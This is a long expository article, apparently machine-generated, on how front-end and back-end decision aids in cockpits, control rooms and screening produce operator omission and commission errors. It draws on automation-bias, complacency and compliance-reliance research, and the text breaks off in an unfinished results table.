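# Front-end and back-end decision support and the errors each produces

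## What front-end and back-end aids are

A decision aid is a device or program that helps a person judge a situation or choose a response to it. Pilots, control-room operators, soldiers and doctors all use them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, classify these aids by the part of the decision they support. A front-end aid helps the operator understand the situation by gathering, filtering, combining or interpreting information, but leaves the choice of response open. A back-end aid recommends a response or carries one out. Both kinds will sometimes be wrong or fail to give a needed warning, and much of the research is about whether the operator's own errors at such moments depend on the kind of aid.

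The collision-avoidance equipment on an airliner includes an example of each. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, plots nearby aircraft on a cockpit display. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, the display is meant to help the crew spot other aircraft out of the window and keep track of the traffic. Crews should not manoeuvre based on it, because a plotted bearing can be off by as much as 30 degrees, some aircraft may be missing, and the display does not show where the others intend to go. When the computed risk of collision becomes high enough, a synthetic voice issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be at their closest. The pilot must follow it, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.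 The pilot therefore does nearly all of the thinking when using the display, but almost none when following an advisory.

### The two phases of a decision

Kathleen Mosier and Ute Fischer introduced the terms "front end" and "back end" in 2010 to describe decisions that people make in complex and changing environments. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) describe the mental work in each in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a report for NASA. The front end is the judgment phase, in which the operator notices a problem, searches for information about it, diagnoses the cause, assesses the risk and works out how much time there is. The resulting judgment can be as simple as seeing that there is not enough fuel to reach the destination, or as involved as a diagnosis pieced together from several systems. Mosier (2013), in *Judgment and Prediction*,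 counts prediction as front-end work too, so an aid that forecasts where two aircraft will be in a minute still supports judgment.

The judgment triggers the back end, which is the decision phase. The operator may remember a course of action, or find the prescribed one in a manual, and then adapt it to the circumstances. Some situations also require the operator to mentally simulate a possible response, plan a sequence of steps, or compare alternatives. Mosier and Fischer distinguished the two phases because designers and trainers have to approach them differently.

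Few products are purely front-end or back-end aids. Mosier and colleagues review more than thirty cockpit tools, roughly half of which support both phases. ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions to one another, supports only the front end. TCAS supports every front-end and back-end function on their list. It therefore makes more sense to classify a particular output, such as the traffic display or the voice command, than the whole product.

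### Four stages and the degree of automation

An older paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides the same process more finely, into four stages that a machine can take over: information acquisition, information analysis, action selection and action implementation. The machine may do none, some or all of the work at each stage. The first two stages make up the front end and the last two make up the back end. The examples in this table follow Mosier and colleagues.

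| Stage | Phase | Low support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Front end | A general alarm | An alert that names the affected system |
| Information analysis | Front end | A display that combines several readings | A suggested diagnosis |
| Action selection | Back end | A choice of possible actions | A single command, such as "climb, climb" |
| Action implementation | Back end | The aid acts once the operator consents | The aid acts on its own |

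Support can be high at one stage and low at the next. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of THAAD, an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles. Its automation is fairly high for acquiring information, analysing it and selecting an action, but low for carrying the action out, so a person keeps control of that step.

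Single-line scales of automation cannot represent a case like that. Thomas Sheridan's 1992 scale has ten levels, from a human who makes all the decisions to a computer that decides and acts autonomously. The computer already offers alternatives for action at the second level. Mica Endsley and David Kaber's 1999 scale also has ten levels, and Mosier and colleagues point out that none of them varies the support for the front end. The two scales also rank the same aid differently. A computer that offers some alternatives is at level three on Sheridan's scale but resembles level seven on Endsley and Kaber's. A reader who learns only that an experiment used "a higher level of automation" may not know whether the aid changed the operator's judgment, the response, or both.

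Researchers now often combine stage and level into one rank order, the degree of automation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) say the degree rises when an aid serves a later stage or gives more support within a stage. By this rule, a command outranks a list of options, and a suggested diagnosis outranks a combined display. But the rule does not determine whether a suggested diagnosis, which is strong support at an early stage, outranks a bare list of options, which is weak support at a later one. This gap matters because some researchers believe failures become more harmful at the step from analysis to action selection. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the predictive value of level-of-automation frameworks altogether, while Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the degree of automation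 as a model of trade-offs.

The same distinction has several other names. Parasuraman and colleagues use the terms "information automation" and "decision automation". Mosier and colleagues contrast information automation with "control automation", such as an autopilot, but they say that information automation may also do some of the deciding and acting, so their term does not refer strictly to front-end aids. Display experiments often compare "status" with "command" displays. In Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder's 2001 study of in-flight icing, a status display showed where the ice was on the aircraft, and a command display showed what the pilot should do about it.

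### Recommending and executing aids

Back-end aids differ in who performs the action. A recommending aid proposes an action for the operator to take, and an executing aid performs the action, with or without consent. Collision avoidance exists in both forms, and the resolution advisory is the same in each. With the basic system, the pilot flies the advisory by hand. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) describes a function that lets the autopilot fly the climb or descent while the crew monitors it. Airbus developed the function to avoid excessive or incorrect reactions by crews. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation, adds that a pilot who prefers to fly the manoeuvre manually can follow guidance bars on the flight display.

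Executing aids vary widely in how much control they leave the operator. On Sheridan's scale, the computer acts at level five if the operator approves, and at level six unless the operator vetoes in time. From level seven upward it acts without asking, and the levels differ in whether the operator is told afterwards.

These aids can fail the operator in different ways. A wrong recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it, so the operator is the last check. A wrong action by an executing aid takes effect by itself, and the operator has to notice it and step in. An aid that asks for consent falls in between. It carries out the action, but an operator who approves a bad one with a single keypress has made an error much closer to following bad advice than to overlooking a fault. An executing aid can also stop working, which leaves the operator with a task he or she has not been doing.

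### Omission and commission errors

An omission error occurs when the operator fails to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it, although other available evidence showed it. A commission error occurs when the operator follows an aid's wrong output although other available evidence contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives a cockpit example of each. A pilot relying on the autopilot makes an omission error by not correcting a drift in altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter disagrees with the flight plan. A pilot makes a commission error by shutting down an engine on a false recommendation, although the other indicators contradict it.

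Mosier and colleagues leave the condition about available evidence out of their short definitions, which define a commission error as incorrectly following an automated directive or recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the condition as part of the concept and find it already implied in a 2000 paper by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick. They seem right to insist on it. If two pilots follow the same wrong navigation instruction, and only one has instruments in view that contradict it, the aid has failed both, but only that pilot could have caught the failure. An experimenter who omits the condition would count the aid's errors as the operator's.

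Contrary evidence should also count as "available" only if the operator can get it in time and it is good enough to justify overriding the aid. A pilot who receives a resolution advisory may see an aircraft well clear and conclude that the advisory is mistaken. EUROCONTROL warns that this aircraft may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and that the one that did may be about to manoeuvre on an advisory of its own. The pilot has only seconds to find out. If the advisory was wrong, it would be odd to say that a pilot who obeyed it made a commission error. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias even when contradictory evidence was present.

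Researchers explain omission and commission errors with two further terms, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the use of an aid's output, or its silence, as a substitute for seeking and weighing information. Complacency is insufficient checking of an automated process that the operator assumes to be working. Mosier and colleagues describe automation bias as a flawed way of deciding and complacency as a flawed way of monitoring. The distinction affects the remedy, since lapses of attention call for better monitoring or more noticeable signals, while biased decisions call for better use of information. But automation bias and complacency can cause the same error. A pilot who misses an altitude drift may have taken the aid's silence as proof that all was well or may have stopped looking, and the error alone is not enough to tell which.

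Jovchevski and colleagues further divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, which they think closely resembles complacency, the operator never consults the contrary evidence. In the strong form, the operator knows of the evidence and defers to the aid anyway. This division is harder to apply in practice because people can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows, an effect Mosier and colleagues discuss as "looking-but-not-seeing". Such cases fit neither form well, because the operator consulted the evidence but was not usefully aware of it.

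Complacency is hard to judge because someone has to decide how much checking would have been enough. Neville Moray, Toshiyuki Inagaki and Makoto Itoh argued in 2000 that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability warrants. Mosier and colleagues find this reasonable but reply that aircraft automation is so reliable that the rule would lead to almost no monitoring. An observer who counts glances at a display and calls the total too low therefore needs to justify a standard for the right number.

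The kind of task also affects which error an experimenter can observe. In a monitoring task, the operator and an automated alarm both watch a process for faults. The right response to a fault is usually obvious, and the experimenter counts the faults that the operator misses when the alarm stays silent. In a command task, the operator chooses among actions with the help of an aid, and the experimenter counts the bad choices that follow bad advice. Parasuraman and colleagues describe a command task from a 2007 study by Ericka Rovira and others. Participants saw a map of a simulated battlefield with enemy, friendly and artillery units and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy target and pick a friendly unit to engage it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts about each, such as the distance between the units. The other aids ranked all the pairings, gave the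 top three, or gave only the best one.

If a researcher tests a front-end aid with a monitoring task and a back-end aid with a command task, any difference in errors may come entirely from the tasks, because people have few chances to follow bad advice while monitoring and few chances to overlook an unannounced problem in a command task. Front-end aids can produce commission errors, as when a false fire alert leads a pilot to shut down a healthy engine.

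### Cases near the boundary

Suppose an aid diagnoses an engine fire, and the manual has exactly one procedure for an engine fire. The aid belongs to the front end because its output is a diagnosis, which the pilot can still test against other readings. But a pilot who accepts the diagnosis has, for practical purposes, also accepted the response, so such cases provide little evidence of any difference between the two kinds of aid. A well-known 1990 air-defence experiment by William Crocoll and Bruce Coury may have this problem. One aid gave status information about a target, and another recommended an identification of it. Parasuraman and colleagues class the recommended identification as decision automation, which is defensible if the target's identity determines whether to engage it. But identifying a target seems a lot like diagnosis, and on that reading the experiment compared weaker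 with stronger help at the front end.

The sources disagree about which lists of options count as back-end aids. Mosier and colleagues place any aid that presents a choice of actions in the action-selection stage. Parasuraman and colleagues count the unranked list of pairings in the battlefield task as information automation, and the ranked list as a low level of decision automation. They reason that a ranking puts a value on each option, whereas an unranked list leaves the valuing to the operator and keeps the raw data in view. Their distinction seems better, because an operator can follow or reject a ranking, but an unranked list contains no recommendation to follow. It works less well for an unranked shortlist, because whoever programmed the aid to show three options out of twenty has already judged the other seventeen.

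Alarms can imply an action without naming one, and their wording is a poor guide to which ones do. TCAS usually issues a traffic advisory, with the words "Traffic, traffic", before a resolution advisory. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, states in training slides that crews shall make no manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory. It is purely a front-end output, meant to help the crew find the other aircraft and prepare. The announcement "monitor vertical speed" also sounds like a call for attention, yet EUROCONTROL lists it as the wording of a resolution advisory that can mean "do not descend". A stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when a stall is near, names no action, but pilots have a trained response to a stall warning and must put it ahead of a resolution advisory. An alarm works as a recommendation, whatever its wording, if training and procedure attach a single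 immediate action to it.

A filter that hides items from the operator is a front-end aid, since it shapes the information and proposes nothing. It can still close off responses, because pilots cannot choose to avoid an aircraft they do not know about. The TCAS traffic display covers at most 30 nautical miles, and in crowded airspace the range may shrink to as little as 5, so a crew looking at an empty display may have traffic nearby. Some cockpit systems hold back even engine-failure alerts during the busiest phases of flight, to avoid distracting the pilots. Filters also complicate the definition of an omission error. An operator who misses a hidden item has made an omission error if the item appeared somewhere else, such as on another instrument or through the window, but the miss is due to the aid if the filter removed the only trace of the item.

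## What theory predicts about the errors each aid causes

An aid can fail by not reporting a problem or by giving a wrong output. The table lists the operator error that theory predicts for each failure in front-end aids and in both kinds of back-end aid.

| Aid | The aid is silent | The aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end aid | The operator overlooks the problem (omission) | The operator believes a false alert or diagnosis and responds to it (commission) |
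| Recommending aid | The operator takes the lack of advice to mean that nothing needs doing (omission) | The operator carries out the wrong action (commission) |
| Executing aid | The aid does not act, and the operator does not notice that the task is undone (omission) | The operator approves the wrong action (commission), or does not notice it and step in (omission) |

Front-end and back-end aids can each cause both omissions and commissions. The best-known failures are omissions with front-end aids, such as when an alarm never sounds, and commissions with back-end aids, such as when somebody follows bad advice. But people also follow wrong diagnoses, which are errors by front-end aids. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave some engineering students an aid that named the fault in a simulated life-support system and left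 the response to them. When the aid named the wrong fault, six of the 14 students accepted it, although the system's readings contradicted it.

An executing aid can also lead to an omission by doing the wrong thing. If an autopilot levels off at the wrong altitude and the pilot fails to notice, the pilot's error is an omission because the pilot did not follow any advice or approve anything.

A single failure can lead to errors of both commission and omission. If an aid identifies the wrong valve as faulty, an operator who believes it will repair a healthy valve and leave the broken one alone. The two columns also overlap a little. A green light that means "no threat" is an output that may be wrong, but the error it can lead to is an omission.

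### How operators come to make these errors

Manzey and colleagues describe three mechanisms that can lead an operator to follow a wrong output. In their simulator, the readings needed to check a diagnosis stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, which makes the operator's checks easy to track.

One way an aid can cause errors is by leading the operator to check less. When the aid is right several times in a row, the operator trusts it more and starts to skip some checks. Skipping becomes a habit because nothing bad happens while the aid is still right. When the aid is eventually wrong, the operator doesn't open the reading that would have shown the error. Seeing the aid fail reduces trust, and Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to affect trust much more than one success.

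Another mechanism is discounting, in which the operator opens the reading, understands that it contradicts the diagnosis, and follows the diagnosis anyway, perhaps because a broken sensor seems more likely than an error in the aid.

An operator can also look at the reading without taking it in. Because checking has become routine, the operator clicks on the right gauge but gives it little thought and comes away believing that it showed the expected value. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at. Their click logs and participants' answers to questions suggest that the two lapses of attention explain far more of the errors than discounting does.

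The same mechanisms can produce omissions if the operator relies on the absence of an alert as they would on a diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both errors in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that attention plays the central role in each. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that neither experience nor simple practice removes it.

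None of these steps depends on whether the aid's output is a diagnosis or a command. If back-end aids are more dangerous, the reason must be indirect. For example, a recommendation might be harder to check than a diagnosis or might carry more authority.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a weak and a strong form of automation bias. The weak form corresponds to withdrawn attention, and they link it to saving mental effort. In the strong form, the operator knows of the contrary evidence. This form corresponds to discounting, and they link it to trusting an aid more than its abilities warrant.

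One could doubt that the strong form of automation bias exists. Jovchevski and colleagues' main example is an experiment by Rosbach and others, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment in favour of the AI's. Twenty-nine of these switches improved the estimate, and 38 replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But an unsure expert who had seen the AI do well before could reasonably defer to it, and would sometimes be wrong as a result.

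On one account, overtrust is a mismatch between the operator's trust and the aid's real abilities, so the operator's self-confidence is not part of the definition. For example, a loan officer might hesitantly judge an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, then accept an AI's "high risk" label despite knowing that the AI's data include too few people with such incomes. The officer has a specific reason to distrust the aid in this case, and being unsure does not make it reasonable to ignore that reason.

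The example shows that strong automation bias is possible, but not whether it occurred in the pathology experiment. A split of 38 to 29 is close to even and does not show that any particular expert had grounds to distrust the AI. A trust game by Klingbeil and others, which Jovchevski and colleagues also cite, seems to be better evidence. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and then received advice. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. If low confidence were the whole explanation, participants should have followed the expert's advice too.

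Front-end aids also seem able to cause strong automation bias. The advice to cooperate was a back-end recommendation, but the AI's estimate of tumour cells was a front-end output.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that people can trust a warning system in two ways. Compliance means acting when the aid signals, and reliance means not acting when it is silent. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, write that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance leads to omission errors. The terms also apply to back-end aids, where carrying out a recommendation or approving an action is compliance, and leaving an autopilot alone because nothing has flagged a problem is reliance.

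In principle, compliance and reliance should depend on different facts about the aid. Suppose that a fault is present on a share p of occasions, and that the aid signals a share H of the real faults and gives a false alarm on a share F of the occasions without one. By Bayes' theorem:

Chance that a signal is right = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Chance that silence is right = (1 − p)(1 − F) / ((1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H))

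A sensible operator's compliance should depend on how often the aid's signals are right, and their reliance on how often its silence is right. These rates can differ greatly when faults are rare. Suppose that faults occur on one occasion in a hundred, and that an aid catches 95% of them and gives a false alarm on 5% of the other occasions. In 10,000 occasions, the aid signals 95 real faults and gives 495 false alarms, so only 16% of its signals are right. It stays silent 9,410 times and misses a fault on only five of those occasions. The operator should therefore be quite sceptical of a signal but can almost always trust silence. Such an operator will rarely follow a false alarm without checking, but will probably overlook most of the five missed faults.

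Real operators do not keep compliance and reliance so separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students track a moving target with a joystick while also watching a gauge for faults, which an aid announced aloud. For one group the aid gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and for another it missed 32 of 40 faults. The false alarms reduced compliance, as expected, but they also reduced reliance. Even while their aid was silent, these students tracked the target worse than a group with a perfect aid, presumably because they were watching the gauge. The misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

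The students knew which kind of failure to expect, and this probably helped those whose aid missed faults. They accepted the lack of an alarm for only 5% of the faults it missed, while the other group accepted 35% of the false alarms. These percentages are weak evidence of how operators would respond to unexpected failures, such as a missed fault from an aid they have never seen miss one.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested aids that made both kinds of mistake. Sixty students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", then looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. The researchers measured how much each cue shifted students' willingness to report a threat, compared with trials without cues. Raising the green cue's accuracy from 75% to 95% had no detectable effect on compliance with the red cue.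 But when the red cue was only 75% accurate, students did not rely on the green cue at all, even though it was right 90% of the time.

The groups were small, so the experiments may have missed an effect of green-cue accuracy on compliance. Both still suggest that designers cannot adjust the two errors independently. A more sensitive alarm catches more faults, but its extra false alarms can also make operators stop trusting its silence. Operators may then make fewer omissions on the faults it still misses, but have less attention for other tasks. Wiczorek and colleagues also found that their students would have done better by simply following the cues, so people do not always trust aids too much.

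### Omissions without complacency

Alberdi and colleagues argue that complacency, which designers often blame, is only one of many possible reasons an operator overlooks a problem that an aid did not flag. Their argument concerns front-end aids, because they concentrate on alerting tools that do not suggest actions. Much of it comes from their work on breast screening software, which marks areas of X-ray images that might show cancer. A specialist reads the images and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests.

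The software can change how the specialist searches. A specialist who must look at every mark and work out why it is there has less time for the rest of the image. This extra work can cause an omission even if the specialist distrusts the software. The specialist may also dismiss a correct mark because it sits among many obviously false ones.

The software can also change how much evidence the specialist requires. A specialist who might have recalled a patient because of a moderately suspicious feature may now wait to see whether the software marks it too. Alberdi and colleagues call this a raised diagnostic threshold, and they think it can be a reasonable response. A useful tool increases the number of correct recalls but may also increase the number of unnecessary ones, and a screening programme has a limited capacity for recalls. Specialists keep the total down by becoming stricter about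 unmarked features. They may miss fewer cancers overall but still miss some that they would have found without the software.

If the areas an aid leaves unmarked almost never contain cancer, it makes sense to spend less time searching them. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance". Moray similarly argues that people should check a system only as often as its reliability warrants. An omission error, in the sense used here, therefore does not by itself show that the operator was careless or should have worked differently.

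A common remedy is to make the operator record a provisional judgment before seeing the aid's output. Alberdi and colleagues warn that this may fail if the omissions come from a raised threshold, and that the extra step could make matters worse if they come from time pressure. They also include complacency among the causes. Their diagram of causes is a set of plausible conjectures and does not give the share of omissions that each one explains.

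### The argument that back-end aids are riskier

The main argument against back-end aids is that a recommendation hides the values behind it, checking it requires reasoning backward, and operators who do not choose for themselves lose track of the situation.

The premise about values builds on Parasuraman and colleagues' distinction between ranked and unranked lists. In the battlefield task, an operator who sees only a recommended pairing cannot tell how the aid weighed the distance between the units against the distance to headquarters, so the operator cannot spot a mistaken weighting. Parasuraman and colleagues add in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* that people who receive recommendations may stop looking for options of their own.

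A bare command hides the values behind it, but front-end aids hide values as well. Whoever sets an alarm's sensitivity decides how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid a miss, and the operator who hears the alarm cannot see that decision. A diagnosis also hides how much weight the aid gave each sensor. An aid that recommends actions, however, can show its reasons. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes a naval display that lists the planned responses to an approaching contact and marks the range within which each would be effective. A moving pointer shows where the contact is now, so the officer can see the suggested action and why it is due.

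Hutchins and colleagues cite Andre and Wickens for the premise about backward reasoning. Normally, a person interprets the situation and then picks a response. To check a command, a person has to start with the response, work out what situation would justify it, and then find out whether that is the actual situation. A naval officer told to engage an aircraft would need to list the reasons for engaging it and compare them with the data. Checking a diagnosis takes fewer steps because a diagnosis already describes a situation, so the operator can look directly for the readings it implies.

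This may seem like me­re convenience at first, but it can change whether contrary evidence is really accessible.

Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that evidence counts as accessible if an operator with the right expertise could recognise it as contradictory. Even with identical instruments, an operator checking a command needs a longer chain of inference to see the contradiction than one checking a diagnosis. The difference shrinks if the aid also displays its diagnosis, and it may vanish if operators have already chosen a response and only need to compare it with the aid's. Some bad recommendations are also easier to spot than a subtle misdiagnosis, because their consequences would be obviously unacceptable.

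The remaining premise is that people who choose their own response keep the situation in mind because they need to understand it to choose. Zhang's thesis on AI decision support found that people were especially likely to rely too much on recommendations when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. Zhang suggests supporting the steps leading to a decision instead of recommending the outcome, and explored this approach for pilots who may need to divert to another airport. The finding fits the premise, since someone facing a hard decision may have no answer of their own to compare with the aid's. But it does not show that people would have relied less on a diagnosis.

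The premise looks stronger for aids that carry out actions than for aids that recommend them. When Manzey and colleagues took the aids away, participants could still diagnose faults at least as well as before, whichever aid they had used. Only those whose aid had carried out the repairs failed to improve at stabilising the system by hand, and that effect was weak. Participants seem to have lost practice at what the aid did for them, but not their understanding of the system. However, they had all received explicit warnings to check the aid, and they used it for only a few hours.

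### The arguments that front-end failures do more harm

An error at the front end can corrupt every later step. An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis may choose the right response to a problem that does not exist, and checking the response against the diagnosis will not reveal the mistake. If only the recommendation is wrong, the operator may still have an accurate picture of the situation, which contradicts the recommendation.

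This is a good reason to worry about wrong diagnoses, but a weaker reason to prefer back-end aids. A back-end aid usually has to diagnose the situation before recommending an action, so a wrong diagnosis will corrupt its recommendation too. A fair comparison would give two groups the same wrong diagnosis and add the matching recommendation for only one. Any extra errors in that group would be due to the recommendation.

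An operator can see a bad recommendation and question it, but has no reason to look for an item that a filter has removed. If the filter removed the only trace of an item, missing it is not an operator error, so an experiment that compares aids only by operator errors could make a harmful filter look safe. The officers who evaluated early versions of the naval system seem to have had a similar concern, since they wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage.

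Operators might also check an aid more when it is about to act than when it only gives advice, because they know a mistake will take effect. Manzey and colleagues discuss a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others that seems to support this. One aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and another also carried out the repairs unless the operator vetoed them. Operators using the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses, and they coped better when the automation failed completely.

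But the veto aid always waited for a fixed interval before acting, so its users gained nothing by hurrying. Manzey and colleagues used an aid that acted as soon as the operator approved, and its users accepted diagnoses faster than the other groups. On the most complex faults, they also skipped more of the necessary checks. The veto aid's users may therefore have checked more because they had to wait, not because they were concerned about what the aid would do.

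### Predictions that experiments can test

These arguments lead to four predictions:

- If a front-end aid and a recommending aid rest on the same wrong diagnosis, and both display it along with equally accessible evidence, operators should make about as many commission errors with each. More errors with the recommending aid would suggest that a recommendation has some persuasive force of its own.
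- Recommending aids should do worse when they give a bare command, because the operator then has to reason backwards to check it. Showing the diagnosis and the reasons should remove much of the difference. If it does not, hidden values and backward reasoning are probably not the main problem.
- Operators should check an executing aid less when quick approval saves them time. If a veto aid and a consent aid impose the same wait, the difference in checking should mostly disappear. If operators still check the veto aid more, the prospect of automatic action probably does make them more careful.
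- Operators should overlook more unflagged problems as an aid's silence becomes more trustworthy, even if they report little trust in the aid. To separate the causes, an experimenter would need to record where operators look and how much evidence they require before acting. Complacency and overload should both reduce the search, but a raised threshold can cause omissions even when the search is complete.

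## Laboratory monitoring tasks

Experimenters can induce both omission and commission errors with a simple monitoring task. They give people instruments to watch and an aid that alerts them when they need to act, then omit a few alerts and make a few others false. If the instruments stay accurate and visible, anyone who misses a problem that had no alert (an omission error) or follows a false alert (a commission error) had the information needed to avoid the mistake.

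### Gauges, waypoints and an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her work with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment of this kind with 80 undergraduates. Each student watched a screen divided into four. In one quarter, the student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on an aircraft symbol. This task was continuous and took the most attention. In another quarter, a square moved slowly across a map, and the student pressed one of two buttons whenever it touched a red or blue triangle, to simulate reporting a position by radio. A third quarter showed four gauges. When a gauge went into a red zone, the student had to press that gauge's button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. The student had ten seconds to respond before the gauges returned to normal on their own.

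Half of the students also had an aid, which used the remaining quarter of the screen to display messages that combined an alert to an event with a command for handling it. Each student dealt with 100 events over eight runs of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six of the events, and for six others it gave a command that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right, so they had no good reason to follow the aid when it conflicted with either.

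Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Skitka counted any response to these events as a success, even pressing the wrong button, so a miss means the student did not respond. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

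| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka gives no separate score for the unaided group on the six wrong-directive events, since those students had no directive to follow. Subtracting the other rows from the group's total leaves about six correct responses. The totals, 89% with the aid and 84% without it, cover all 100 events, though Skitka's discussion at one point presents them as performance on ordinary events. On the 88 events where the aid worked, students responded correctly to 94% with it and 82% without it.

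So the aid helped on balance. Students who used it got about 11 more ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the 12 on which it failed. If students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on roughly one event in five, but they would probably have checked such a poor aid more.

The students underestimated the aid, so an inflated opinion of it doesn't seem to explain their errors. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and their guesses about its directives were off by about as much. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They answered these questions after the task, so they may have been describing how they had worked.

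The experiment compared students who had an aid with students who had none. It shows that one aid can cause both omission and commission errors in the same people in little more than an hour, but it did not vary the stage of the decision that the aid supported. Every aided student got the same mixture of alert and command, so a false message that a gauge was in the red could have misled them through either part or both. The higher rate of commission errors does not show that the command was the more dangerous part, because students had different things to notice when the aid was silent than when it gave a wrong directive.

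### Accountability, training and a second crew member

Skitka's follow-up used the same screen with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through a set of two-digit multiplications. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report this result in a journal article.

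The co-pilots had sums to do and could also see the aid's messages, so they may have relied on it for the same reasons as the pilots, which would have made them a weaker safeguard. People also tend to make less effort at a job they share, which Skitka discusses as a possible drawback of adding a crew member. The result may not extend to crews whose members check different sources of information.

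The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and others that they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. Only this group made clearly fewer commission errors, averaging 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 for the "could check" group and 3.31 for the "must check" group. The aid added "Verify" to every directive for half of the students, but this made no detectable difference.

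None of this reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because a directive gives the operator a definite moment to check something. Without a directive, a student who wants to avoid omissions has to keep scanning the gauges and the map while also tracking the circle, and knowing about the error does not make that easier.

Accountability seems to help more generally. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that in two experiments with simulated flight tasks, one with students and one with commercial pilots, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the aids checked them more and made fewer errors. However, people who feel accountable may be more careful to begin with, so an employer who simply tells staff they are accountable might get a smaller effect.

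These are studies of remedies, and in none of them is a front-end aid compared with a back-end one.

### A simulated life-support system

Testing whether the stage matters requires a task in which one aid can stop at a diagnosis while another goes on to recommend or act. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The simulated system keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges until a component fails, for example because a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to work out which of nine possible faults has occurred and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator or the aid has to keep the affected part stable. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the warning light stays red.

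Operators must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon as fast as they can whenever it appears. Checking an aid's diagnosis takes time that they could spend on these side tasks.

For their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group worked manually throughout. The other three each had a different aid that identified the fault. The front-end aid left the rest to the operator, the recommending aid also listed the actions to take, and the executing aid showed its plan and carried it out once the operator consented.

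All the students had learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and had passed a test on it. Manzey and colleagues told the aided groups that their aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Everyone then worked manually for 40 minutes. Over the next two hours, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one incorrectly. Everyone then went back to working manually.

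The aids clearly helped when they were right. Their users diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91% in the manual group. The executing aid helped most. Its users identified faults faster than the other aided groups and kept the oxygen closer to its target. Their on-time recording of carbon dioxide also improved as soon as they received the aid, while the other aided groups improved more slowly.

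### The same wrong diagnosis from three aids

Manzey and colleagues had expected the more highly automated aids to cause more commission errors. They did not find this.

| Aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right |
|---|---|---|
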